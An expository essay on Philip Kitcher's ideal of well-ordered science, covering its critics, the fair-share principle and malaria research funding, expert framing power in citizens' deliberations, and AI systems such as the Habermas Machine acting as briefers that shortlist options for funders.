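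Working backwards from an agenda to a graph is just as hard. Magnus imagines a community that decides to clone sheep. Its reason might be what cloning reveals about development, the benefit to ranchers, people's interest in sheep, or some mixture of these. Two communities could fund the same projects while disagreeing about why any of them matter. Their agendas would probably diverge only later, when the ranchers had what they wanted and the embryologists did not.

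Even weights that everybody accepted might not last. Kitcher notes that a community's ideas about significance will almost certainly change between choosing its research and seeing the results, partly because the results will be surprising. A community that organised its research to achieve as much as possible by today's standard could later judge it by a very different one. He suggests that the community might then regret whatever choice it had made, or be content with almost any choice.

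In Kitcher's ideal deliberation, representatives of the public supply the weights missing from the graph by saying how strongly they want each outcome. Experts then estimate how likely each project is to produce those outcomes.

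## What is well-ordered science, and can its ideal guide a real research agenda?

Science is well-ordered, in Kitcher's sense, when researchers pursue the questions that a group of ideal deliberators would choose. The deliberators would represent everyone research affects, understand what the sciences can currently do, and care about one another's needs. Kitcher imagines this group to provide a standard for judging real research agendas, which he thought philosophers of science had failed to do.

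### The ideal deliberation

The deliberators start with the preferences they already have, many of which rest on ignorance. Magnus gives the example of a woman who eats bananas but has never heard of banana blight. Once the farmers in the group tell her about it, she wants research on how to fight it. Others change their minds when they learn how badly off some of their fellow deliberators are. Kitcher calls these revised preferences "tutored preferences". The deliberators use them to list problems for research to address and decide how much each one matters.

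Experts then work out which projects would address these problems and how likely each is to succeed. In the 2001 version, as the review in Issues in Science and Technology explains, a disinterested arbitrator uses their estimates to draw up several possible agendas. The deliberators discuss what each agenda would cost, whom it would help and whether any of the research would be morally wrong. They then vote for the agenda that best reflects the community's wishes. After the research, they meet again to decide how people should use the results and who should have access to them. If researchers had developed a genetic test, for example, the deliberators might decide whether insurers could ask for it.

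*Well-Ordered Philosophy?* (Jung, Kaiser and Seide 2013) describes Kitcher's 2011 version of well-ordered science, in which the deliberators learn about the state of research before they say what they want. To find experts, they defer first to scientists in general, who defer to the relevant field, whose members defer to a subfield, and so on down to particular people. If the experts disagree, the deliberators hear every forecast, the reasons for it, and the forecaster's past record. In this version, the deliberators also represent the whole human population, including people not yet born.

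Tutoring is meant to remove ignorance, and Kitcher adds "mutual engagement" to remove selfishness. Each deliberator tries to promote whatever the others come to want after tutoring. Magnus doubts that everyone could take part in this, even in imagination. His example is a religious zealot who thinks that the world is very young and that science is the enemy of faith, and who would scoff at the experts' reports. These beliefs are so central to who he is that if we imagine him accepting the reports, we are imagining somebody else. Magnus would leave such people out and doesn't think this is a great loss, but the deliberation would then no longer include every human point of view.

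### Rival ways of setting the agenda

Kitcher contrasts his ideal with several other arrangements, which Goodstein lists in his review. Under internal elitism, scientists decide among themselves what to study. Under external elitism, they share the decision with "paymasters", the people with the money to support research. Kitcher thinks rich democracies now work this way, and objects that they tend to neglect the interests of less privileged people. Under vulgar democracy, research follows the wishes of the majority, however little they know, which Kitcher fears would be a "tyranny of the ignorant". Richardson, who reviewed the 2011 book, reports that Kitcher still rejects both self-governing science and majority rule by untutored citizens, but now has a much fuller account of what a better democracy would be.

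Goodstein prefers internal elitism, and accepts paymasters reluctantly when he needs funding. He and the physicist Richard Feynman used to discuss why some scientists kept making important discoveries while others with equal technical skill did not. Feynman decided that the successful ones chose problems whose solutions unexpectedly clarified other problems. Goodstein calls this ability good taste and says that democracy has nothing to do with it. He is probably right, but Feynman's test concerns only how problems are connected. A physicist with excellent taste may know which problem in physics will most help the rest of physics, but have no special insight into how to divide money between physics and malaria research.

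There isn't much evidence about which arrangement works best. In 1998 a committee defended the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, against the charge that it put scientists' curiosity ahead of patients. The committee pointed to the agency's unparalleled record in basic biology. Kitcher answered that the agency's funding was unparalleled too, so nobody could tell whether another way of setting priorities would have done more good with the same money. Goodstein observes that history has no control group. That is a problem for critics of the present system as well as its defenders.

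Kitcher asks real institutions to arrive, by whatever route, at the agenda that the deliberators would have chosen. This doesn't require replacing grant committees with citizens' assemblies. Larroulet Philippi (2019), in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, quotes his warning that a population-wide imitation of the procedure would probably be "an extraordinarily bad idea", since real people are imperfect and their discussions are costly. Magnus remarks that a benevolent central office might produce well-ordered science best. A committee of scientists or a sensible billionaire could also produce it, as long as they funded what the deliberators would have picked.

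Brown thinks this fits badly with the account of democracy that Kitcher takes from John Dewey in the 2011 book. On Brown's reading, Dewey would have wanted citizens to actually take part, even if the resulting agenda was further from the ideal one.

### Why measure science against an imaginary vote?

Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, agrees that we need a standard but sees no good reason to adopt Kitcher's. In 2001 Kitcher had no agreed measure of well-being and no method for adding up different people's interests. He tried to avoid both problems by relying on a democratic procedure, because his readers already took democracy for granted. But Kitcher himself denies that truth as such is the goal of science, even though everybody values truth. Keren applies the same reasoning to democracy: everybody might value it without having to accept that an imaginary vote fixes the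 goals of science.

Some people defend democracy by pointing to its effects. John Stuart Mill argued that taking part in public decisions improves people's characters, but an imaginary vote can't have this effect because nobody takes part in it. Others say that majorities tend to be right. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if each voter independently has a better than even chance of picking the better of two policies, the majority of a large group will very probably pick it. If each voter has a 60 percent chance, a majority of 101 voters will be right about 98 percent of the time. Keren grants that we can imagine voters who meet the theorem's conditions perfectly, but their reliability is no use if we can't tell how they would vote. He adds that if officials could get the benefits of democracy by consulting imaginary votes, there would be much less reason to hold real ones.

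Keren finds arguments from equality more promising, but he doesn't think they lead to Kitcher's ideal either. If everyone has an equal right to property, people may spend their own money on research that the deliberators would not have chosen. Utilitarians, who give equal weight to everyone's well-being, might want scientists to have more say over questions with no practical use, because the answers matter more to scientists than to most other people. For example, whether astronomers study near or distant galaxies makes little difference to a bus driver's life.

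By 2011 Kitcher had a different argument for his ideal, which applied his general theory of ethics to research. On this theory, a moral conclusion is acceptable if everyone would endorse it in an ideal conversation. Keren replies that people in this conversation might endorse utilitarianism. That principle would then determine who should choose the research, and it might not give everyone an equal say.

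Kitcher could answer that the deliberators want to promote one another's wishes, so they already take account of how much astronomers care about galaxies, and might well leave that choice to the astronomers. This deals with the example but doesn't fully answer Keren. If we trust the deliberators because we expect them to be fair to astronomers and bus drivers, then their agenda is good because it is fair, and we could have appealed to fairness directly.

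### Commercial research

Other critics accept that the ideal might be attractive but think it too far removed from how research works. Longino asked on what grounds privately funded research could come under it. Kitcher found the question peculiar and replied that anyone committed to well-ordered science should strenuously resist the privatisation of research, because markets respond to the untutored preferences of the rich and powerful. He complained that more money went into reducing obesity and halting hair loss than into finding a vaccine for tuberculosis. This is a clear judgement against commercial research, but a government that agreed with it would still have to decide what to do about the drug companies.

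In *Commercialization and the limits of well ordered science*, Fernández Pinto (2015) argues that the ideal is limited in several ways as a guide to today's commercial science, because Kitcher paid too little attention to how the organisation of research had changed in recent decades. In her thesis, *Learning from Ignorance* (2014), she had already called for a way to identify and evaluate the problems that private funding creates for knowledge.

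The charge seems fair to the 2001 book but less so to *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science* (Reiss and Kitcher 2009), which examines the drug industry in detail. About 55 percent of the $125.8 billion that the world spent on health research in 2003 was private money. Reiss and Kitcher put the cost of developing a new drug at about $800 million, so companies will ignore a disease if the people who have it can't together pay that much for a drug. A disease with 20 million sufferers who can each afford $10 would bring in only $200 million, so every company could ignore it without having miscalculated.

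Kitcher's general reply to such critics is that they confuse an aim with the means of reaching it. He says that finding the means takes a great deal of empirical knowledge, which he lacks, but that without an aim our efforts at improvement would be "leaps in the dark". Larroulet Philippi answers with an argument from the economist Amartya Sen. People can see that a society becomes more just when it reduces discrimination against women, even if they have no idea what a perfectly just society is. And a description of the perfect society wouldn't necessarily help them judge which of two imperfect ones comes closer to it.

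Kitcher did suggest some methods in 2011, including citizens' panels and deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of the public questions experts before giving its opinion. Irzık and Kurtulmus, in *Well-Ordered Science and Public Trust in Science*, point out that most critics have ignored these suggestions, though they concede that the criticisms have force.

### Mendel's peas

Jeremy Simon worries that well-ordered science would have excluded some of the best research in history, such as that of Galileo, Boyle and Semmelweis, because hardly anyone saw the point of it at the time. Magnus thinks these three were working on central questions of their day, but he offers a better example. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, and biologists recognised their importance only in 1900. Deliberators in the 1860s would not have put the experiments on their agenda, because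 the experts advising them would have seen no reason to.

Simon's own solution is to count a question as significant if it interests even one person. Mendel's questions about peas would then qualify, but so would how many e's appear in a library's books, and the standard would not help a funder decide how to divide the money.

Magnus considers three answers on Kitcher's behalf. One is to use a significance graph of the connections that really hold, which Magnus rejects because anyone who had such a graph would not need the experiments. Kitcher could instead say that the deliberators would set aside some money for long shots, since the experts would tell them that research often leads to surprises. His procedure allows this but doesn't help anyone decide which long shots to fund.

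Magnus's remaining answer relies on natural curiosity. Basic research often bears on big questions people already wonder about, and the deliberators could choose projects on that basis. People have always wondered why children resemble their parents, so deliberators in the 1860s might well have funded research on heredity. They might not have funded Mendel's, though. The botanist Carl Nägeli, one of the few experts who corresponded with Mendel, didn't see why his results mattered. But any system that depends on experts has this weakness, including the one Goodstein defends.

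Magnus also thinks curiosity makes the outcome of the deliberation indefinite. What people become curious about can depend even on the order in which they hear about the options, and Kitcher specifies no order. So there may be no fact about which basic research the deliberators would choose. Kitcher could leave curiosity out, apply his ideal only to practical research, and let basic researchers study what they like, but then nobody could use the ideal to choose between a telescope and a particle accelerator.

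### Can anyone know the verdict?

Even if the deliberators would reach a definite verdict on everything, the verdict would be of little use if nobody could find out what it was. Irzık and Kurtulmus credit this objection to the philosophers Matthew Brown and Heather Douglas, and Larroulet Philippi develops it most fully.

He begins by separating ideal answers from ideal procedures. John Rawls's principles of justice are an ideal answer to what a just society looks like. Rawls derived them from an imaginary choice, but anyone with the principles can apply them without going back to that choice. Free and fair elections are an ideal procedure for deciding who should govern. Nobody can work out the winner in advance and skip the vote, and the result is acceptable because the election was fair. People who believe in an ideal procedure should therefore copy it as closely as they can.

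Larroulet Philippi classes well-ordered science as an ideal answer, since Kitcher wants institutions to match the deliberators' choices, not copy their discussions. He admits that parts of Kitcher's 2011 book read differently, but they deal with simpler matters, such as rules for experiments on animals. Kitcher says that no actual conversation of this kind is possible about the research agenda, so anyone using the ideal has to know which agenda the deliberators would choose. Rawls stated his principles, but Kitcher has never written out the agenda, and Larroulet Philippi argues that nobody could.

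Rawls had made his problem much easier. The people in his imaginary choice don't know what position they will have in society (the "veil of ignorance"), so they cannot argue from their own circumstances. They all want the same basic goods, and they choose from a short list of principles. One person working alone can try to work out what they would choose, though philosophers still disagree about whether Rawls got it right.

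Kitcher's deliberators know who they are, and they want different things. Together they represent every human perspective, including those of people not yet born. They must decide which of all possible projects should go ahead and how much funding each should receive, with no short list to choose from. There are more than four trillion ways to divide a budget among just ten fields in steps of one percent, without counting the choices among projects within each field.

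Perhaps a real group could give us a clue. Political scientists sometimes bring together a mini-public, a small group of citizens who resemble the wider population, to learn about and discuss an issue. Larroulet Philippi doubts that this would work, because no real group can represent every interest in the world, give each member a wide understanding of all the sciences, or make everyone devoted to the wishes of strangers. He is surely right about a complete agenda, but he may be asking too much when the comparison is simple. We don't need to reproduce the whole deliberation to guess how well-informed and considerate people would rank research on tuberculosis and hair loss.

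### Global health as a test case

Kitcher admits that the deliberators' decisions are often hard to predict, but he thinks they would adopt what he calls the fair-share principle. Under this principle, research on each disease should be proportional to the suffering it causes, leaving aside differences in tractability. If a respiratory infection causes twice as much suffering as a certain cancer, and scientists have equally promising approaches to both, research on the infection should get about twice as much money. Reiss and Kitcher call the principle a necessary condition of well-ordered science, even for people who don't accept the ideal deliberation.

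Kitcher's target is the "10/90 gap", in which less than 10 percent of the world's spending on health research goes to the conditions that cause 90 percent of the disease burden. The gap still exists, according to *On the unfairness of the "fair-share principle" for health research* (Wang, 2025). Researchers usually measure the burden in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which combine the years people lose by dying early with the years they live with a disability.

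Reiss and Kitcher give figures for 2001, when the global disease burden was 1,470 million DALYs and the world spent $105.9 billion on health research. The last column of the table shows each condition's share of the burden multiplied by the total spending, which assumes that all the money could be divided among diseases.

| Condition | Burden (million DALYs) | Actual research funding ($ million) | Fair share ($ million) |
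|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 46.49 | 288 | about 3,350 |
| Tuberculosis | 34.74 | 378 | about 2,500 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 148.19 | 9,402 | about 10,680 |
| Diabetes | 16.19 | 1,653 | about 1,170 |

Malaria received less than a tenth of its fair share, while diabetes received about 40 percent more than its fair share. Reiss and Kitcher report that of the 1,393 new drugs regulators authorised between 1975 and 1997, only 13 were for tropical infectious diseases. Wang notes that in 2004, Kitcher and James Flory concluded from such figures that individual researchers had a responsibility to help, for example by moving from arthritis to infectious disease.

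Larroulet Philippi replies that the principle applies only within medicine, because we can't use the amount of suffering that diseases cause to compare medicine with education or cosmology. The second reply is that an objective measure of well-being might have made the comparison possible, but Kitcher has rejected such measures.

He also replies that nothing in the ideal shows that the deliberators would choose this principle. They might prefer to help the worst off first, or disagree about tractability. Suppose two diseases cause equal suffering, $100 million is available, and each dollar spent on disease B relieves four times as much suffering as a dollar spent on disease A. Deliberators who want to relieve as much suffering as possible would give everything to B. Those who think both groups of patients have an equal claim to researchers' efforts would split the money evenly. Those who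 think both groups have an equal claim to relief would give $80 million to A and $20 million to B. Well-informed and considerate people could hold any of these views.

Dale Jamieson had raised a similar suspicion in his 2002 review in Issues in Science and Technology. Kitcher believed that well-ordered science would not further harm the worst off. Jamieson imagines a policy that brings enormous benefits to everyone else but harms the worst off so slightly that they would hardly notice. He can't see what would stop the deliberators from adopting it. If the right process is what makes an agenda acceptable, Kitcher has to accept agendas he dislikes.

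Wang doubts that the principle is fair. In 2019 back and neck pain made up 3.37 percent of the world's disease burden, and malaria and tuberculosis together made up 3.8 percent. If the problems were equally tractable, the principle would give back and neck pain almost as much research money as malaria and tuberculosis combined, although an average case of malaria is much worse than an average case of back pain. The philosopher Joseph Millum has proposed giving extra weight to severe conditions, but he leaves open how much.

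The result also depends on the choice of budget. Wang cites a study of the World Health Organization's budgets from 1994 to 2007, which found that 87 percent of the money went to infectious diseases, though these caused less than 15 percent of deaths and DALYs. Judged by that budget alone, infectious diseases were getting far too much. Flory and Kitcher had looked at the world's research spending and found that malaria and tuberculosis were getting too little. Both findings can be correct, since an international agency may reasonably concentrate on diseases that other funders neglect.

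Wang's other main complaint is that estimates of disease burden cover only the immediate causes of ill health. Chagas disease, for instance, is common among the rural poor because the insects that carry it live in the cracks of badly built houses. Research on cheap housing might prevent more of it than research on a drug, but a budget that divides all the money among diseases leaves none for housing research.

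### Recognising a badly ordered agenda

Malaria research in 2001 looks badly underfunded even if the fair-share principle is the wrong formula. Deliberators who wanted to reduce total suffering would have given it more money, and so would those who put the worst off first or who thought that all patients had an equal claim to help. Keren similarly says that the neglect of poor people's diseases would fail any plausible test of equality. The problem wasn't hopeless either, since the World Health Organization now recommends two malaria vaccines. We can therefore be fairly sure that the deliberators would have rejected the agenda of 2001, though we don't know which one they would have chosen.

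Magnus thinks the ideal is good enough for this purpose. People can use it to criticise research on the mild problems of a few if it crowds out research on the severe problems of many. They can also object to research that someone will probably use to do harm, or that ignores effects the wider community cares about. They can't use the ideal to decide exactly how much to spend on space exploration and how much on particle physics.

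For malaria, ordinary principles of fairness are largely enough without the imaginary deliberators, because the unfairness is obvious once someone has seen the figures. The deliberators are more useful when the people setting an agenda sincerely believe it is fair. Keren suggests that if we have reason to think ideal deliberators would disagree with us, we should check whether we have forgotten somebody's interests or given too much weight to our own.

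The ideal is easy to misuse, however. *CoARA Will Not Save Science from the Tyranny of Administrative Evaluation* (Baccini, 2025) applies it to a 2022 European agreement under which funders and universities promise to judge research mainly by peer review instead of by counting publications and citations. Baccini objects that governments and evaluation agencies define quality and impact without broad public deliberation, and that a select group of scientists then applies their definitions. These may be good reasons to distrust the agreement, but they concern the procedure, while Kitcher's standard for an agenda concerns the outcome. To show that the resulting agenda is badly ordered, Baccini would also need evidence that researchers end up neglecting questions the deliberators would have chosen. Critics of malaria funding had such evidence and could say that $288 million was far too little,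 though not whether the deliberators would have settled on $2 billion or $5 billion.

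## How much power lies with those who describe the options to the people deciding?

After Kitcher's deliberators say which problems matter to them, experts and an arbitrator turn those problems into a few possible agendas, and the deliberators vote on them. The experts and the arbitrator have no vote, but the deliberators can choose only from the agendas they are given. This gives the experts and the arbitrator framing power, which is the influence people have when they select, describe and order the options for others.

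Kitcher wants impartial arbitrators to describe the options, which excludes people who would profit from the result. But even an impartial arbitrator has to leave out almost every possible agenda.

Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues discuss a similar division of labour in *Experts and evidence in deliberation* (2020). The philosopher Thomas Christiano wants citizens to choose the aims of policy and experts to work out the means. John Parkinson objects that citizens rightly care about means too. People who want fewer deaths from malaria may care whether researchers develop a vaccine or release genetically modified mosquitoes. Kitcher partly avoids this objection because his deliberators also vote on the agendas, but they know the agendas only from the experts' descriptions.

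### Steering a vote without voting

The simplest way for experts to steer the vote is to leave out an option. Suppose the deliberators want fewer people to suffer from Chagas disease, and the experts list a vaccine and two drugs. If none of the experts works on housing, they may not think of research on better houses. The deliberators then choose a drug, although nobody has told them anything false.

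How the options are grouped can also change the outcome. Suppose 60 of 100 deliberators want to spend most of the money on infectious diseases and 40 want to spend it on astronomy. If there is one agenda for each, infectious diseases win. If the arbitrator instead offers separate agendas for vaccines and drugs, and the 60 divide evenly between them, astronomy wins with 40 votes to 30 for each of the others. A ballot on which people rank all three agendas would prevent this.

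Experts also have to tell the people deciding how likely a project is to succeed. Suppose a project would save 10,000 lives if it worked, and careful specialists put its chance of success anywhere from 5 to 15 percent. Its expected benefit is between 500 and 1,500 lives. If a rival project would almost certainly save 1,000, an expert who reports only one figure from that range has more or less made the choice for them. Reporting the whole range is more honest, but it leaves them unsure which project is better.

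The order of the options can decide a vote even when everyone has firm preferences. Suppose three equally large groups rank research on malaria, crops and astronomy as follows:

- Malaria, crops, astronomy
- Crops, astronomy, malaria
- Astronomy, malaria, crops

Suppose two thirds of the deliberators prefer malaria research to crop research, two thirds prefer crop research to astronomy, and two thirds prefer astronomy to malaria research. If they vote on two fields at a time and the winner faces the remaining one, the field that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the research agenda.

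Discussion may make such cycles less common. They can't arise if the rankings are single-peaked, meaning the options can be arranged along a shared line so that everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. In *Disaggregating deliberation's effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) found that discussion at a meeting of residents from the New Haven area in Connecticut brought their rankings closer to this pattern, especially on the less familiar of the two issues they discussed.

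### Does ideal deliberation have a single outcome?

So far the deliberators' preferences have stayed fixed, but the order in which people learn things can also affect what they want. Magnus takes this argument from a debate about well-being. According to full-information accounts, the best life for someone is the one she would choose if she knew what every life open to her would be like. The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati object that people respond differently to the same information depending on its order and context. There is no natural order in which to show someone all her possible lives, so there may be no single life that she would choose.

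Magnus applies the objection to the stage at which Kitcher's deliberators tell one another about their interests. He thinks the order in which they speak may not matter much for practical needs, such as stopping banana blight. But a deliberator's curiosity about dinosaurs may depend on whether the palaeontologist speaks before or after an astronomer with spectacular pictures. If one order leads the group to fund a fossil dig and another leads it to fund a telescope, Kitcher's ideal gives no reason to prefer either result.

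Kitcher could reply that ideal deliberators have plenty of time to go back to anything they heard earlier. That would help if they had only forgotten the palaeontologist, but what people hear first can also affect what they ask about next. It might be better to stop expecting a single outcome and call research clearly well-ordered if the deliberators would fund it whatever order they heard things in. Malaria research would probably pass this test, but the fossil dig might not. This fits Magnus's use of the ideal as a guide for criticising priorities, which he adapts from a suggestion by Rosati.

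The size of the order effects determines how much of the agenda this leaves open. Magnus relies on the general psychological claim and on teachers' experience with their classes, without measuring the effects.

### What changes people's minds in real deliberations

Citizens' juries, which are small, varied groups of people who hear witnesses, discuss an issue and make recommendations, offer some evidence about briefing. Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, followed 47 jurors in three Scottish towns who had to propose principles for building wind farms. On the first day, each jury heard an overview from an academic, then two witnesses in favour of wind power or wind farms and two against. The jurors returned two or three weeks later to deliberate. They filled in questionnaires at the start and end of both days,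 and the researchers scored their support for wind power from −12 to 12.

| Jury | Start | Change while hearing evidence | Change during the break | Change while deliberating | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldstream (no wind farm) | 2.73 | −1.93 | +1.07 | −1.00 | 0.87 |
| Helensburgh (wind farm proposed) | 0.43 | −7.00 | +0.21 | −1.85 | −8.21 |
| Aberfeldy (existing wind farm) | 4.28 | −1.06 | −1.11 | +0.17 | 2.28 |
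| All jurors | 2.64 | −3.11 | −0.02 | −0.81 | −1.30 |

Most of the overall change came on the day the juries heard the evidence. Support fell far more in Helensburgh than in Aberfeldy, even though the juries heard nearly the same case (two of the five witnesses were different in Coldstream). The study can't show what a differently slanted briefing would have done, because no jury received one.

Thompson and colleagues also describe a jury of twelve in Queensland, Australia, whose members changed their minds much more before the formal discussion than during it. In the earlier phase, they had talked informally and questioned witnesses, and they knew they would soon have to defend their views, so the information may not explain all of the change. In Ireland in 2011, researchers gave a control group the same information packs as the members of a citizens' forum but no group discussion, and the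 control group's opinions changed less.

The New Haven experiment also suggests that reading a briefing isn't enough to change people's views. All 133 participants received balanced materials about expanding an airport and sharing property tax revenue between towns. The researchers randomly chose which issue each group discussed first, and surveyed everyone before the groups switched. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* reports that people who had discussed revenue sharing changed their views on it dramatically, while those who had only received the materials did not. But participants also questioned panels of experts and advocates during the discussion sessions, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of talking to neighbours from that of listening to experts.

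Discussion had a smaller effect on views about the airport, probably because people already knew about it. The most popular local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport in the previous year but mentioned revenue sharing only seven times. Most research projects are even less familiar to the public than revenue sharing was, so the people who describe them may have unusually great influence.

Nesta's *What actually changes people's minds in a deliberation?* gives an example of a few well-chosen facts having a large effect. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, and its partners asked 72 people to divide ten points among six reforms of political party funding. More public funding received 13 percent of the points at first, and 14 percent after expert videos and small-group discussion. Its share rose to 22 percent after the organisers showed how Ireland, South Australia and the United States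 fund their parties. Participants treated the American system as a warning and the South Australian one as proof that public funding could work. There was no control group, so the extra time may have contributed. But the organisers chose the three examples, and participants might have reacted differently to a country where public funding had gone badly.

Nesta's *We dropped the expert Q&A from half our workshops. It barely mattered* reports another test, in which the foundation randomly assigned 280 people to workshops on AI in public services with or without a live expert to question. Attitudes moved by about 0.39 points on a five-point scale in both groups. Experts could still have influenced both groups, because everybody had watched nine short videos made with experts, and Nesta had studied in advance what people would want to ask. Leaving out the live expert gave the makers of the videos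 more control over the briefing.

### Who picks the experts?

Someone also has to decide who counts as an expert. Magnus imagines a deliberator devoted to astrology who wants astrologers to report on the planets alongside the astronomers. If a community's recognised experts believed in astrology, they might include horoscopes among the possible projects. Magnus accepts this consequence because he thinks Kitcher's ideal is meant to separate serious questions from trivial ones, not good methods from bad.

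The choice of experts can depend on who is available at the weekend. Roberts and colleagues report that the organisers of the Scottish juries approached 25 people to find seven witnesses, and chose one from the project's own board because nobody else was available. All seven were men, although the organisers had invited several women. At least three of the witnesses thought their role was to educate the jurors, but the organisers had asked most of them to raise issues and perspectives.

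Organisers of two national climate assemblies gave experts different roles. *Opening-up or closing-down climate deliberations* (Demski, Cherry and colleagues, 2025) reports that the British assembly of 2020 gave expert opinion a privileged place in both the discussions and the recommendations, while in the French assembly of 2019 and 2020, citizens developed proposals themselves over several rounds. The paper also cites a study of the Irish assembly, which found that the assembly's choice of proposals depended partly on how often speakers had mentioned them.

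A Dutch exercise came closer to Kitcher's vote on agendas. More than 10,000 people compared climate policies online, using experts' estimates of what each policy would do. *Experts and expertise in practices of citizen engagement in climate policy* examines this exercise and the Irish assembly, and reports that besides supplying information, experts influenced the design and helped formulate recommendations.

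Experts don't always dominate, but Newig reviewed 92 studies in *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens' Assemblies?* and found substantial evidence that they influence what citizens recommend. He doesn't consider all of this influence improper, since people should be able to change their minds when they learn something. The risk of undue influence is greatest when time is short, the subject is highly technical, or nobody can see how the organisers chose the experts. Most decisions about research funding meet at least one of these conditions.

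### AI as the briefer

An AI system could do the work of both Kitcher's experts and his arbitrator. The Habermas Machine, developed by researchers at Google DeepMind, already does something like the arbitrator's job for small groups that disagree about political questions. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works. Each member writes a short opinion. One language model drafts group statements, for example 32, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winner or a few popular drafts. Members then write criticisms, and the system repeats the process with new drafts.

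In the original experiments, published in 2024, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. The groups were also less divided afterwards. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, they found that the simulated election mattered most. Much of the machine's success therefore came from discarding drafts that the participants never saw.

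Somebody has to choose the rule for combining the predicted preferences. Suppose three members would give one draft 9, 9 and 1 out of 10, and another 6, 6 and 5. Adding the scores favours the first draft by 19 to 17, while counting only the lowest score favours the second by 5 to 1. Researchers tried both kinds of rule in an earlier system. The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead, partly because people could gain an advantage by exaggerating how strongly they felt. It gave majority and minority opinions proportional weight at first, but gave minorities extra weight after the round of criticism.

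People's approval is also weak evidence that a summary is complete. Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, discuss an experiment in which GPT-4 helped produce a small set of statements representing many people's opinions. On abortion policy, 84 percent of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view excellently or exceptionally. A participant can judge whether a statement represents her own opinion, but not whether the set leaves out someone else's. If the system were selecting research projects, she would find omissions even harder to judge, because she may never have heard of the projects it rejected.

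The Habermas Machine is designed to find common ground, but AI systems can also argue for one side. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Francesco Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either another person or the model. When GPT-4 had some personal information about its opponent, it was the more persuasive debater 64 percent of the time, excluding ties. Without that information, it had no statistically significant advantage over people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with nearly 77,000 participants and 19 models. Extra training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27 percent, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to reduce accuracy.

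The researchers in these experiments told the models to persuade people about politics. A system that summarises research proposals for a funder has different instructions and may have much less effect. But it also chooses what the funder reads, so it can influence the decision without winning an argument.

Lazar and Manuali point out that summarising already involves selecting and combining, and that in the extreme case it turns many opinions into a single decision. They would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions and use them to help people find information and hold their leaders to account. The two uses are hard to separate when an AI system writes the briefing for a funder's vote. The funder may regard the briefing as information, even though the system has already removed most of the options.

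### Choosing from a shortlist

Suppose an AI system reads 1,000 proposals and gives a funder a list of five, from which she chooses one. The system has made 995 of the 999 rejections, but that alone doesn't show that she has lost control. If the 995 were all hopeless, or she would have rejected them herself, the system has just saved her reading. Her control depends on whether she would have chosen the same proposal from the full list, which she can't tell from the shortlist.

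She has even less control if the system can predict what she will choose. Suppose she always picks the project with the highest stated chance of success. A company that wanted her to fund a particular project could have the system list it alongside four less promising ones. She would compare the five carefully and make her own decision, but the company would know in advance what she would decide. The Habermas Machine already predicts people's rankings of statements, so this kind of prediction isn't far-fetched.

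The funder can always refuse the whole list, but she needs some reason to suspect that a better option is missing. Ministers and foundation directors have the same problem with human advisers. AI could make the problem more widespread, because many funders may use the same model. If the model leaves out a kind of project, all of them may overlook it.

### Reducing framing power

Funders could ask several briefers to compete. The Scottish juries did this with witnesses for and against wind farms, and Newig found that competing experts helped citizens reach independent judgments. Two AI systems trained on much the same material are less useful as rivals because they may leave out the same projects. Telling one of them to look for what the other missed would help.

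The people deciding can also choose their own experts. According to *The Experts the People Want*, by Jacobs, Sipma and Praprotnik, members of the 2025 Dutch climate assembly did so as far as possible. Roberts and colleagues generally favour giving participants more say over witnesses, but warn that newcomers may not know what to ask and may pick witnesses who agree with them. One Australian jury on nuclear power first heard witnesses chosen for it, then selected others from a list of 85.

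Randomising the order of the projects is an easy remedy. Organisers can show the same projects to different groups in different orders and compare the results. If every group chooses malaria research, its place in the order probably didn't matter. If the choice keeps changing, the organisers have no stable preference to report. Randomising the order doesn't correct for projects that were left off the list.

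Publishing the criteria for the shortlist lets people object to them. A funder who learns that a system favours projects likely to succeed within two years can ask for a longer period. But a vague criterion such as "importance" leaves most of the judgment to the system, and publishing even a precise one doesn't show whether the system applied it correctly.

That requires someone to look at the rejected options, though not all 995. Suppose the funder would judge 5 percent of them better than anything on the shortlist. If she reads 60 at random, the chance that she finds at least one of these is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. If she finds none, she has good reason to think that the system hasn't left out many projects she would prefer, though it could still have left out one outstanding proposal.

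The rejected proposals also include only ideas that somebody thought of. The people deciding need a way to add their own options, as another Australian jury on nuclear power did when choosing witnesses. An advisory group had suggested 160 names, and the jurors added 40 more.

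## Should funders set the problems or let researchers choose, and what follows for AI?

Funders can let researchers propose their own projects and have reviewers choose among the proposals. This is called investigator-initiated funding, and most grants for basic science work this way. In mission-directed funding, the funder names a problem, such as landing on the Moon or making a malaria vaccine, and pays people to work on it. Anyone who sets an AI system to do research faces a similar choice about how much of the problem to specify in the instructions.

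### Polanyi, Bush and Bernal

The British crystallographer J. D. Bernal made the classic case for planning in *The Social Function of Science* (1939). He argued that research could do far more for people's food, health and housing if scientists and the state organised it for that purpose. He wanted plans to stay flexible and leave room for basic research, but he did not trust private firms or scientists' own habits to produce the research people needed.

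Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, spent years opposing central direction of research. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he imagined a group of people completing a giant jigsaw puzzle. If they divided the pieces and worked separately, they would get almost nowhere. A supervisor couldn't direct them either, because the best next step depends on which pieces the others have just fitted. They do best when they work in sight of one another and each watches for a gap to fill. Polanyi thought that scientists coordinate themselves similarly, by following one another's results.

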